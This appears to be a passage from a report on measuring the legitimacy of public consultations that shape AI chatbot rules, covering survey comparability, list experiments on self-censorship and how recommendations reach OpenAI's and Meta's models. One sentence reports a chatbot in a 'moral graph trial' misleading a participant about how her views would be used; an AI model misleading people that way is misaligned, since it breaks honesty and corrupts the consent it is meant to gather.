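An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an imaginary case that survey respondents rate on the same scale they use for their own case. For a value-setting process, it might read: "A company asks 500 people chosen by lot which rules its chatbot should follow. It adopts half of their recommendations and does not explain why it rejected the rest. How fair was this process?" Since the description is the same everywhere, if ratings of it differ between countries, respondents may be using the scale differently.

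In this invented example, people in two countries rate their own process and the description from 1 to 5:

| | Own process | Fixed description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Country B | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |

Country A's process looks fairer than country B's on the raw ratings. But people in country A rated their process no fairer than the imaginary process described to them, while people in country B rated theirs fairer. When researchers compare each country's rating of its own process with its rating of the imaginary one, country B's process looks fairer.

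Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004, in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, and found a reversal of this kind in real data. Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs, but the Chinese ratings were lower after the researchers used the vignettes to adjust both.

Comparing ratings person by person is safer than subtracting averages, because it doesn't require the step from 3 to 4 to be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Researchers record whether each participant rated their own process below, equal to or above the description.

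One of the method's two assumptions is *vignette equivalence*, which means that people in every country understand the description in the same way. This is doubtful for the example above, because "chosen by lot" may sound fair in a country that has held citizens' assemblies and careless in one that hasn't. People may also imagine different companies.

*Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for the vignette as for their own process. Politeness can prevent this. A participant may rate the real process a point higher because its organiser is asking, but has no reason to flatter the imaginary company in the vignette. Adjusting the ratings with the vignette then does not remove the effect of politeness from the comparison.

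There is evidence against both assumptions. In *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested them with survey data from England on older people's mobility and cognitive functioning, and rejected vignette equivalence for both. Their stricter test also rejected response consistency for both, although a weaker test did not reject it for cognitive functioning. The respondents all lived in one country, and equivalence is probably harder to achieve across several languages. Legitimacy also has no measure comparable to a walking speed test, so it would be harder to check whether the correction had improved the ratings.

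Researchers can use several vignettes to partly check whether respondents understand them as intended. If one imaginary company follows the participants' recommendations and another secretly discards them, nearly everyone should rate the first as fairer. If many people in one country rate the second as fairer, there is probably a problem with the translation or the description.

An organiser also has to decide whether to remove differences in expectations. Suppose people in country B give low ratings because they expect more of companies. The vignette corrects for this, which helps when comparing how well organisers ran each process. But those expectations are part of perceived legitimacy in country B, so a company that wants to know whether the public there will accept its process should look at the raw ratings too.

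### Meta and Stanford's forums on AI agents

In October 2024, a year after their forum on chatbots, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports a total of 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They discussed questions such as how much an agent should remember about its user. Describing its forums in general, Meta says it uses polling firms to recruit a representative sample in each country and helps participants with technology, internet access and childcare where needed.

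Chang and colleagues point out that the organisers recruited each country's sample independently and that the forum "should be seen as five independent deliberations". A difference between two countries could therefore come from recruitment or from how the discussions went, as well as from national opinion.

Participants deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. With four languages for five countries, Nigerians and South Africans presumably both used English, in which case translation can't explain differences between those two samples, although the same English word may have different associations in each country. The choice of languages also affects who can take part. Most Nigerians and South Africans don't speak English as a first language,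 and fewer than half of Indians speak Hindi as one.

The people who give the final ratings may be a small share of those first surveyed. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national deliberation whose topics match those of the 2024 forum. The baseline survey had 1,068 respondents, 570 entered the treatment and control groups, and 271 completed the survey after deliberation. If more dissatisfied people drop out in one country than in another, the first country's ratings will look better for that reason alone.

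The industry-wide forum of November 2025 was a separate event, in which Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta. It had 503 participants in India and the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes them as nationally representative samples.

Stanford's and Meta's summaries of the two forums contain little that would help anyone compare ratings:

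| | 2024 forum | 2025 industry-wide forum |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 887 in five countries | 503 in two countries |
| Languages | English, Hindi, Turkish, Arabic | Not stated |
| Ratings of the event | Participants "rated the forum highly", with no figures by country | None given |
| Test of comparability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A summary might well leave out a technical test that the researchers ran, so the last row doesn't show that they skipped it. The lab offers a full briefing on the industry-wide forum on request, and anyone comparing the two countries should ask about the test.

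Findings that compare options within each country need less evidence that ratings are comparable between countries. For example, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both India and the United States preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. If Indians rate everything a point higher than Americans do, both options' Indian ratings rise by a point and their order stays the same. A claim that Indians like tailored agents more than Americans do would be much less reliable, because the higher Indian ratings could be due to this general tendency.

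### A forum with ratings for two countries

Meta and Stanford held another forum in November 2025, on wearable AI such as smart glasses, with participants in India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 93.3% of the 261 Indian participants, who deliberated in Hindi, found the event valuable. Among the 319 American participants, who deliberated in English, the figure was 87%, according to a companion report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The two percentages aren't necessarily comparable, even though chance would rarely produce a 6.3-point gap between simple random samples of these sizes.

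Answers to another question also give reason for doubt. Among Indian participants, 50.9% agreed that the discussion platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", compared with 20% of Americans. Since 93.3% of the Indian participants found the event valuable, at least 44% must have both found it valuable and agreed with that statement (93.3 + 50.9 − 100), if everyone answered both questions.

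These answers could be sincere. Gelauff and colleagues explain that the platform privately encourages quiet participants to speak and can suggest arguments the group has neglected, and a participant could reasonably call that influence and approve of it. The Hindi wording may also have been milder than the English.

Habitual agreement is another possible explanation. The least popular proposal in India after deliberation was to have no rules for AI glasses in public in a future where many people wear them. It had 32.2% support, so at most about 32% of participants in India can have agreed with everything. If 32% did, and no Americans did, about 28% of the remaining Indians would think the platform tried to influence opinions, and about 90% would find the event valuable. Both figures are close to the American ones. Habitual agreement may explain much less than this upper limit, but the 6.3-point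 gap is too small to prove that Indians valued the event more.

The ratings of policy proposals show how much a correction for response styles can matter. After deliberation, participants rated five answers to the question of who should decide how people use AI glasses in public, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average across all five was 5.77 in India and 4.08 in the United States. Subtracting each country's average gives:

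| Who should decide | India: rating | US: rating | India: relative to its average | US: relative to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 6.91 | 7.06 | +1.14 | +2.98 |
| Governments | 7.05 | 4.25 | +1.28 | +0.18 |
| Companies | 5.70 | 3.18 | −0.07 | −0.89 |
| The AI assistant | 5.07 | 2.69 | −0.70 | −1.39 |
| Nobody (no rules) | 4.12 | 3.20 | −1.65 | −0.88 |

Indians' raw ratings are more favourable than Americans' to having no rules, but they are less favourable when ratings are measured relative to people's other answers. This adjustment also shrinks the gap on government control from 2.8 points to 1.1 and widens the gap on individual choice from almost zero to 1.8.

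The adjusted figures may be wrong, because subtracting the average assumes that the two publics are equally favourable to the five proposals overall. Indians may really be more willing to accept any of these arrangements. Five questions on one subject are too few to separate a habit of giving high ratings from real approval. A better correction would use each person's answers to many unrelated questions.

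The samples also differed in ways unrelated to language. The Indian participants had an average age of 32, compared with 48 for the Americans. Only 17.6% of the Indian participants lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. If younger people enjoy such events more, age may explain some of the gap in the event ratings. Researchers could check this by comparing people of the same age in the two countries.

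The lab's reports also compare how many people across several forums think AI has a positive effect on their lives. After deliberating, 88.7% of Nigerians and 87.8% of Turks in the 2024 forum thought so, compared with 47.2% of Americans in 2025. The lab describes the Nigerians and Turks as the most optimistic and the Americans as the most pessimistic. The 41.5-point gap between Nigerians and Americans is so large that at least part of it is probably real, even though the two forums had different topics and dates. But the 0.9-point gap between Nigerians and Turks is too small to rank them. With about 177 people per country, each figure has a margin of error of around 5 points, before accounting for translation or response styles.

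The lab plans further industry-wide forums and could improve these comparisons by adding three or four items on the fairness of the process, at least one of them reverse-scored, and two vignettes, one describing a better process and one a worse process. This would take participants only a few extra minutes. The researchers could then test for measurement invariance and check whether people in each country rate the better process higher.

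## Moving a process to a different political system

A process that earned high ratings in a democracy may not get honest ratings in a country where criticising the authorities is risky, even if the questionnaire is well translated. Participants there may doubt that any organiser is independent of the state, hesitate to disagree in a group, or expect little from a consultation. AI companies already face this problem. Meta's 2024 forum on AI agents, for example, included Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy.

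In a democracy, a company can hand its process to a university or polling firm to reassure people who distrust the company. Where the state controls universities and decides which firms may run surveys, the same step could make participants more cautious.

### Consultation under authoritarian rule

People in authoritarian countries may have plenty of experience with public consultation. China's national legislature began publishing draft laws online for comment in 2005 and had held more than 300 such consultations by the end of 2024 (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025, *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*). The median consultation attracts only 322 commenters, but 111,208 people commented on the 2018 revision of the civil code.

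In *Authoritarian Deliberation*, He and Warren (2011) explain how consultation can coexist with one-party rule. They distinguish deliberation, in which people influence a decision by giving reasons, from democracy, in which people also have power over the decision, for instance by voting out whoever made it. A government can therefore change a draft in response to people's arguments and still keep the decision entirely for itself. In a later article, they suggest that China's rulers turned to consultation because rule by command copes badly with a complex market society. They think consultation could either stabilise authoritarian rule or lead towards democracy.

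Most value-setting processes also give participants influence but no power, since the company decides what to do with the results. In a democracy, participants whom the company ignores can complain to journalists, legislators or courts. These outlets are weaker under authoritarian rule, so the same process protects participants less. High ratings are compatible with both of He and Warren's futures. Participants may be satisfied because consultation is giving them a real say, or because it makes a system that gives them no power more comfortable.

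Past consultations also affect what people expect. Chinese law requires the legislature to explain which clauses it changed in response to comments and why it left others alone. Fisman and colleagues report that the authorities rarely publish these details with the final law, so contributors don't know whether anyone considered their suggestions. Someone used to this might rate an AI company highly for sending a one-page reply, while a former member of an Irish citizens' assembly might find the same reply insulting.

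Fisman and colleagues also measured how easily people's willingness to object can change. In September 2023 the legislature was consulting on a proposal to punish clothing and speech that harmed "national sentiments", with penalties including five to ten days' detention. The researchers recruited more than 2,000 people and showed most of them one-minute videos from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They then offered to pass on comments anonymously to the official website. Among people who saw no video, 11.4% chose to send an objection. Nationalist videos reduced this share by 4.8 percentage points, and critical videos raised it by 6.6 points. Briefing material in an AI process could have a similar effect, so an organiser might be able to reduce objections by giving participants a one-sided introduction.

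Part of the explanation may be what people think others believe. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated how unpatriotic it was to oppose the law at 5.1 on average, but guessed that others would say 5.7. In a follow-up, about 500 new participants learned how the earlier ones had actually answered. The more emotional of two nationalist videos then no longer affected their willingness to comment. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the follow-up had no group without a video. Still, an organiser could easily tell participants at the start how many people in earlier rounds thought disagreement was acceptable, as long as the figure is true.

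Fear of other citizens can keep people quiet even when the state isn't listening. *Reputational Self-Censorship* examines discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer website, for signs that people withhold opinions to avoid social pressure. Members of a small discussion group have the same reason to hold back. A confidential questionnaire at the end may let them rate the process candidly, but the discussion will still have lacked any arguments they were afraid to make.

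### Asking about unfairness indirectly

*Self-censorship* in a survey means giving a safe answer instead of one's real opinion. Researchers can estimate how common it is with a *list experiment*, in which people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

Suppose an organiser randomly divides 1,000 participants into two groups of 500. Each person in the first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I prefer to meet in the evening", and reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second group does the same with those four statements plus "The process was unfair". If the average count is 2.0 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, the extra 0.3 must come from the added statement, so about 30% of people agree with it. If only 10% say so when the organiser asks them directly, about 20% of participants are hiding their opinion.

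The price of this privacy is a large margin of error. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{1^2}{500} + \frac{1^2}{500}} \approx 0.12$$

or about 12 percentage points either way. The true share of people who think the process unfair could be anywhere from 18% to 42%. Meta's 2024 forum had about 177 people per country, which makes the margin about 29 points and the range 1% to 59%. A forum with fewer than 200 people per country therefore can't use the method reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 14 points between direct and indirect answers, an organiser would need about 800 people per group, or 1,600 in each country.

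The estimate is correct only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they respond to the other four. Someone who agrees with all five has to answer "five", which reveals that they agree with the extra one. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that few people would all accept, such as one about preferring mornings and another about preferring evenings. This also makes the counts vary less. If the standard deviation falls to 0.7, the margin of error for 1,000 people shrinks to about 9 percentage points.

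Careless answers are a more awkward problem because they pull the estimate towards 50%. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, and the difference of 0.5 is read as a 50% chance of agreeing with the added statement. If 10% of participants think the process unfair and a fifth of all participants answer at random, the estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18%, even if nobody has concealed their view. An organiser can check for this by giving another group a list whose fifth statement is plainly false, such as "The forum lasted three months". The estimate for that statement should be close to zero.

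### How much people conceal

Researchers have run many list experiments in China, where direct questions routinely find that around 90% of people trust the central government. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018, soon after China removed the limit on presidential terms. They compare their results with those of Wenfang Tang, who ran a list experiment in face-to-face interviews in 2012–13. The table adds the results of two online surveys from 2020, each with about 2,000 people:

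| Survey | Subject | Support when asked directly | Support in list experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, face to face | Central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| 2018, online | Central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| 2018, online | Local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| 2018, online | Removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |
| 2020, online | Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% | Nearly 30 |

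Nicholson and Huang also cite an online list experiment by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, who found a 25-point gap for confidence in the central government. By comparison, across 21 studies of authoritarian regimes, people overstated their support by 14 points on average, and a list experiment on support for Vladimir Putin in Russia found a gap of only about 7 points.

Differences in method probably explain some of this disagreement. Tang's list included statements that someone could check, such as attending a sports match every week, so it concealed people's answers less well. In face-to-face surveys, some respondents count the items on their fingers. The later surveys were online, where people may worry about surveillance, and online samples in China tend to be young and well educated. People may also have become more guarded between 2012 and 2020.

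Critics think the larger gaps may not be real. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, argues that list experiments are complicated enough to cause more error than the concealment they are meant to correct. He prefers evidence from *In Government We Trust*, where Huang, Intawan and Nicholson used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair the word "government" with good or bad words. They found that the Chinese public implicitly trusts the government. But this implicit trust was unrelated to the trust people reported, so the test can't confirm that someone who claims to trust the government is sincere. People may also have learned to associate the government with good words out of caution.

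People can overstate their trust for reasons other than fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. Some of the overstatement may therefore be politeness, which AI companies also encounter in democracies.

For an AI company, the most useful result is that self-censorship in the 2018 survey varied by topic. The same people concealed little about local government and a great deal about the term limit, so a company cannot correct its ratings by subtracting a single figure for Chinese self-censorship. Calling a chatbot company's process unfair is probably less risky than opposing the president's hold on power, but the difference may be small if officials help to run the process.

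A small forum could use a simpler method from Kazakhstan. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* randomly split respondents into three groups. It reminded one that the government can access their online activity, told another that encryption protected their answers, and gave the third the standard instructions. It then counted how many people chose "Prefer not to answer" on sensitive questions. An organiser could compare the standard instructions with an accurate privacy assurance and leave out the reminder, because it might frighten people. With 100 people per group and about 10% declining to answer, the margin of error is around 8 points, much smaller than for a list experiment of the same size.

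This method detects refusals to answer but not false answers, and the people who refuse may differ from those who answer falsely. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) reviewed four studies of China in *The shadow of social desirability bias* and found that better-educated and wealthier people were less likely to refuse sensitive questions but more likely to answer them falsely. The evidence on age was contradictory. A company can't correct for self-censorship by weighting its sample, because it doesn't know which groups to adjust or by how much.

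A company also should not assume that self-censorship is a problem in every country with restrictions. *Online Repression and Self-Censorship* (2019) reports that some social media users in Southeast Asia were less likely to express political opinions where online repression was most severe, but finds no such link where repression was moderate or low.

### Judging authority by procedure or by results

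If much of the trust Chinese people express is sincere, one popular explanation is *performance legitimacy*, the idea that people accept a government because it delivers growth and public services. If they judge an AI company in the same way, a useful chatbot will increase its legitimacy more than a fair forum will. A second explanation is deference, a social norm of respecting those in authority. In that case, ratings would depend mainly on who organises the process. The Dutch and Swedish experiments described earlier found that participatory procedures and favourable outcomes had effects of similar size, but this may not hold in countries with other political systems.

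Li and colleagues tested the evidence for performance legitimacy. In a 2014 national survey that asked directly about trust in local officials, people who had gained from the expansion of social welfare expressed more trust. In a 2015 national survey that asked indirectly, through a list experiment, the link disappeared or reversed. The two surveys had different respondents, so the type of question may not be the only reason for the difference. The finding weakens one of the main arguments that Chinese citizens judge their government by results, though it doesn't prove that they care about procedure.

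Self-censorship raises average ratings, but it can also create or hide differences between groups of participants. In the same research's 2020 surveys, members of China's ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say directly that they supported Xi Jinping. In the list experiments, however, support was about 20 points higher among the Han. The direct answers had put the two groups in the wrong order, probably because minorities had more to fear.

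The same error can distort measures of losers' consent. Suppose 80% of winners and 50% of losers privately think a process was fair. If winners answer honestly but two fifths of the dissatisfied losers call the process fair because they are afraid to complain, 70% of losers will say it was fair. The measured gap between winners and losers shrinks from 30 points to 10, and the company appears to have won over losers who are still dissatisfied.

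A company can test the competing explanations in the new country by running the survey of outsiders proposed earlier, which randomly varies the organiser and the outcome. If ratings change mostly with the outcome, people are judging by results. If they change mostly with the organiser, the reason may be deference, trust or fear. Including an organiser whom respondents could criticise safely would help separate fear from deference and trust.

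### What people in seven countries want from AI regulation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) examine whom people want to make rules for AI. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, a closed autocracy, and India, which the Varieties of Democracy project classes as an electoral autocracy. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The experiment randomly varied whether the proposals aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

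The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to or subtracted from the chance that a respondent chose a proposal. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety, compared with innovation | Technology firms, compared with government | International, compared with national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3* | −10.5 | −4.0 |
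| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0* | −1.6* | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0* | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4* |

Chinese respondents preferred government over firms most strongly and were the only ones who clearly preferred national rules. But the political system doesn't neatly predict the answers. Brazil, a democracy, was the only country where respondents clearly preferred firms, while Indians had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest other influences, such as how well equipped a state is to regulate technology and whether the country is a leading AI power. With only one closed autocracy in the sample, nobody can tell which of China's results are due to its political system.

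The figures for South Africa, India and the United Kingdom are less precise than the others. Those samples contained few people with little education, and weighting made some respondents count 16 or 17 times. In India, fewer than half of respondents passed a demanding attention check.

The experiment asked who should develop regulation, and none of the proposals gave the public any role. Its results are therefore not enough to conclude that an AI company should run its process with the government in China and on its own in Brazil. Respondents did not take part in a process, lose a vote or judge whether anyone had treated them fairly. They also had to choose one proposal from every pair, so someone who thought neither was legitimate still added to the score of one of them.

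The results also varied by subject. Across all seven countries, technology firms scored 4.6 points lower than government on policing but only 0.6 points lower on the workplace, a difference that was not significant. None of the questions concerned how a chatbot should talk to its users, and people may be happier to leave that to a company than to leave policing to one.

Forced choices remove the problem that people in some countries rate everything higher. They don't remove self-censorship, although they give respondents some deniability, because someone who picks a proposal from technology firms could have picked it for its other features. Part of the strong preference for government among Chinese respondents may still come from people choosing the safe answer.

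In most countries surveyed, people trusted technology companies more than their government, especially in India and South Africa. Trust in the two was correlated (0.44), so people who distrusted one tended to distrust the other. Bringing in the government as a partner is therefore unlikely to win over many of those who distrust the company, and in India or South Africa it might reduce support for the company.

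### Who supports citizens' assemblies

A company might instead look for countries where people already like the idea of citizens' assemblies. In March 2020, researchers asked 14,043 people in 15 Western European countries whether it was a good idea to let randomly selected citizens make decisions in place of politicians. Average support was 4.3 out of 10. About 18% gave the lowest possible score and 6% the highest.

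Support was strongest among people with little education, people who found politics too complicated, and people with a low opinion of political elites. It was 2.7 points lower among people with the most positive view of elites than among those with the most negative. This fits the Irish experiments, in which mini-publics improved the opinions of people who distrusted politicians. But people who accept invitations to assemblies tend to be educated and interested in politics, so the strongest supporters of assemblies are often absent from them.

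Support for assemblies was almost unrelated to how many a country had held, with a correlation of 0.03. Most people have probably never heard of their country's assemblies, so holding one does not give the public experience of being consulted. Support depended partly on self-interest. People who learned that most of their compatriots shared their opinion on an issue were more willing to let an assembly decide it.

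These findings are limited because all 15 countries are established democracies, the question described an assembly that replaces politicians (most assemblies only advise them), and respondents rated the idea after reading two sentences about it. A company's process usually has no politicians to replace, so disliking politicians may not lead people to support it.

The link between distrust and support for mini-publics may reverse in other countries. In *Are Deliberative Mini-Publics Attractive Only to Citizens Living in Consolidated Democracies?*, Paulis compares six European countries with India, Japan, Malaysia and Thailand. In the European countries, support was higher among people who distrusted political institutions, but in the Asian countries it was higher among people who trusted those institutions. In both regions, people who wanted less conflict and more deliberation in politics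 were more supportive.

Paulis attributes the difference to levels of democratisation. That is plausible, because people who distrust institutions with an authoritarian past may expect any official consultation to be a sham. But Japan is a long-established democracy, and four Asian countries are too few to separate the effect of democratisation from other differences between the regions. Whatever the cause, a process that appeals to disaffected citizens in Ireland may attract mainly loyal ones in Malaysia, and their ratings would then be high from the start.

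### A transfer procedure

A company that wants to move a process to a different political system should keep the parts that make it a fair way to decide and redesign those that depend on local conditions:

| Part of the process | Keep or redesign | What this means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Keep the principle | Invite people at random, but check whether the local address or telephone list leaves out migrants or minorities |
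| Promise to participants | Keep | State in writing which decisions are open and when the company will reply to each recommendation |
| Core questions on fairness | Keep | Use the same items, so that changes over time are comparable |
| Organiser | Redesign | Choose a body that local people consider independent, which a survey can establish |
| Discussion | Redesign | Let people submit objections anonymously, and have a facilitator read them out |
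| Records | Redesign | Collect no names with the answers, and don't record discussions that could endanger someone |
| Topics | Redesign | Replace examples that would force participants to criticise officials or reveal a banned opinion |
| Comparison | Redesign | Compare the process with how people there would expect the company to make the rule |

If the company removes every question on religion or politics, it can't claim that the public approved the chatbot's behaviour on those subjects. It should list the missing topics beside the ratings.

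Before recruiting participants, the company should interview people from different groups, including minorities and government critics, about what they could safely say and to whom. If it can't protect participants' identities, or if the authorities demand names, recordings or a veto over the results, it should cancel the process. A promise of confidentiality that the company can't keep is worse than none, because it encourages people to take risks they don't know about.

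The next step is a survey of about 1,600 people who won't take part in the process. It should measure trust in the company, the government and the proposed organiser, and compare direct questions with a list experiment. It can also repeat the earlier test for a serious fault, with half the respondents reading about a sound process and half about a faulty one. If both processes get equally high ratings, the company shouldn't use ratings in that country as evidence of fairness.

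If the survey goes well, the company can run a small pilot. It should not reuse the original country's figures for anything that might have changed, but measure it again: participants' trust before and after, their understanding of what will happen to the results, refusals to answer, dropout, and the ratings of winners and losers. It should stop and redesign the process if people from one ethnic, religious or political group mostly decline to take part, or attend but stay silent, even if the other participants are satisfied.

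A list experiment can also show which claims the company has to give up. In the invented example, 10% of people called the process unfair when asked directly, but the list experiment estimated between 18% and 42%. The company could no longer say that only one participant in ten was dissatisfied, but it could still say that fewer than half thought the process unfair. With 177 participants, the upper limit would be 59%, and the company couldn't make either claim. It could still use the participants' suggestions to improve its chatbot, as long as it didn't present their ratings as public approval.

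## What good ratings leave open: who decides and what is carried out

Suppose a company measures approval perfectly and finds that participants sincerely call its process fair, and that outsiders agree, in every country where people use its chatbot. The company then knows that its process has high perceived legitimacy, but not that it has the right to set the rules, because approving of a decision is different from authorising someone to make it. For example, a tenant may love the colour a neighbour painted their shared hallway but still object that the neighbour didn't ask first.

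### Objections to treating approval as authority

Abiri argues that a constitution written by an AI company has two deficits. The first is opacity, since people can't examine the reasoning behind an AI system's decisions. Publishing the constitution helps by letting anyone debate the general rules, but it doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer. The second is the "political community deficit": the rules don't come from a self-governing public with shared norms. A company that writes them alone is asking everyone else to trust it with political choices.

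Abiri proposes that the public in each jurisdiction help draft a constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would then be required, or given strong incentives, to use it when training their most advanced models. High ratings for a company's own survey are no substitute for this process, because the people who gave them answered the company's questions and cannot make it comply.

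The argument depends on how much power AI companies have. Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and assumes, among other things, that AI will transform power relationships in digital societies. If people can easily do without a chatbot, its maker may need no more public mandate than a newspaper does for its house style. The case for public authority is stronger where people can't avoid the system, for example because their employer or a government office uses it.

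Another problem is that the company controls the agenda. OpenAI chose the prompts for its 2025 survey in advance and acknowledges that they shaped the feedback. It also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Model Spec. At the top are hard rules that users and developers can't override, and below them are defaults that they can. The public therefore had less influence over the hard rules than over the defaults, which individuals could already change for themselves.

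OpenAI can reasonably defend leaving its hard rules out of the survey, because they mostly prevent catastrophic or physical harm and lawbreaking, and a survey of individual preferences is a poor way to set such rules. But a participant who calls the survey fair has not necessarily agreed to leave them out.

Approval also counts for less if people lacked facts that would have changed their minds. In the moral graph trial, for example, a chatbot misled one woman about how the researchers would use her views. An evaluator can test for this by telling participants what they didn't see, such as which proposals the company rejected, and asking them to rate the process again. If approval falls from 85% to 60%, the first figure depended partly on what participants didn't know.

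A high percentage can hide a reasonable objection too. Suppose 90% of participants support letting a chatbot joke about religious dress, and most of the other 10% belong to the one religion whose members will be mocked. The percentage shows how many people objected, but not that they would bear nearly all the harm. A company that wants to take such objections seriously has to publish the dissenters' reasons along with the vote.

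Approval from outsiders doesn't establish legitimacy either. Lafont sees mini-publics as a shortcut past the slower work of persuading everyone else. If outsiders trust them out of the blind deference she describes, a survey finding that 80% of the public trusts a mini-public would only measure how common that deference is.

Ratings are still useful despite these objections, because public acceptance has practical value even if it confers no authority. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) points to growing opposition to data centres and widespread doubt that AI will benefit most people, and warns that a mass movement against AI is possible if developers ignore public consent.

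Low ratings can also expose a failing process. Participants can't see the company's internal review, so their approval is weak evidence about it, but they know whether a facilitator cut them off or a summary distorted their views. Some people give low ratings only because their side lost, so an evaluator should read the complaints as well as count them. If authority over a public requires at least that public's tolerance, low ratings can disprove a claim to authority, even though high ratings can't establish one.

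### Tracing a recommendation to the model

Participants' influence can disappear at any of six stages between what they recommend and what the model does. An evaluator can look for a record of each:

| Stage | Record to look for | How influence can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Participants' own wording and votes | Organisers infer it from answers to other questions |
| Decision | A reply to each recommendation, with reasons and the name of the body that decided | The company defers a proposal and never returns to it |
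| Written rule | The document before and after the change | The new wording is weaker than the recommendation |
| Training | The first model trained on the new rule, and its date | The company publishes the rule but doesn't train a model on it |
| Tested behaviour | Old and new models' replies to the same prompts | The model follows the rule only in familiar situations |
| Report back | Participants' opinions of the rule and the new replies | Participants hear only about the proposals that succeeded |

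In OpenAI's survey, participants' influence was indirect from the first stage. They ranked replies to prompts, and OpenAI turned the rankings into proposals in two ways. In the automated method, an AI model looked for patterns in where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and an AI model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported the changes.

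The automated method relied on an AI model's interpretation of the Model Spec both to find disagreements and to test the solutions, so an error in that interpretation could affect both steps. The researcher noticed that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but reading answers this way becomes impractical with many more people. OpenAI concedes that the only way to know what participants wanted is to ask them about each proposed change and its effects. It did not do this for the final proposals.

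Through internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. Reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. In its 2026 account of how it writes the Model Spec, OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Participants could influence these people but had no vote in their decisions.

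There was a good reason not to adopt every popular proposal. Participants ranked the replies to each prompt without having to weigh one principle against another, so someone could favour erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. They also weren't asked to consider whether a permissive rule might allow political persuasion on a large scale. But a company could explain these risks to participants and ask again. Otherwise its staff have to guess what an informed public would want, and their guess may be biased towards what is convenient.

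OpenAI promised that the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Model Spec. It later said that many changes have come from public feedback, but this is too general to confirm that it kept any particular promise. The document is open source, so an evaluator can compare the versions from before and after August 2025 and look for each adopted proposal. Even finding every proposal would not prove that the survey caused the changes, since some changes were already under way. A dated draft from before the survey would be better evidence of the survey's effect.

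Training comes next and may take a while. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a test on the day of release could come too early. The company's published test scenarios cover as many of the document's rules as possible, with a few examples each. They test whether a model follows the rules, but not whether the rules reflect what participants wanted.

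OpenAI's published survey data would allow a more direct test. The company could have its old and new models answer the original prompts, then ask the original participants to choose between the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If an adopted change worked, participants should favor the new model more strongly on prompts related to that change than on unrelated prompts. The comparison with unrelated prompts is needed because participants might prefer the new model's replies simply because it is better in general.

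### What Meta reports about its forum

In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta describes how it used the results of its forum on chatbots. It credits the forum with shaping some of its most basic design choices. Participants wanted control over personalisation and clear information about data use, and Meta says this guided features such as user notifications. It also says the forum informed its approach to chatbot memory and helped a team decide to give AI agents a more neutral default style.

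The decision about the default style is the most specific of these, because it is a choice that a particular team made. The others are hard to check, because "informed" and "guided" could describe a forum that changed Meta's plans or one that confirmed them. For example, Meta reports overwhelming support for letting chatbots use past conversations as long as users know about it, but a company that sells personalised services would probably have wanted this feature anyway.

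A more convincing account would list all 38 of the forum's proposals with Meta's decision on each, including the popular ones it rejected. It would also give an example of something Meta did that it had planned not to do. Without such an example, readers can't tell how much the forum changed Meta's plans.

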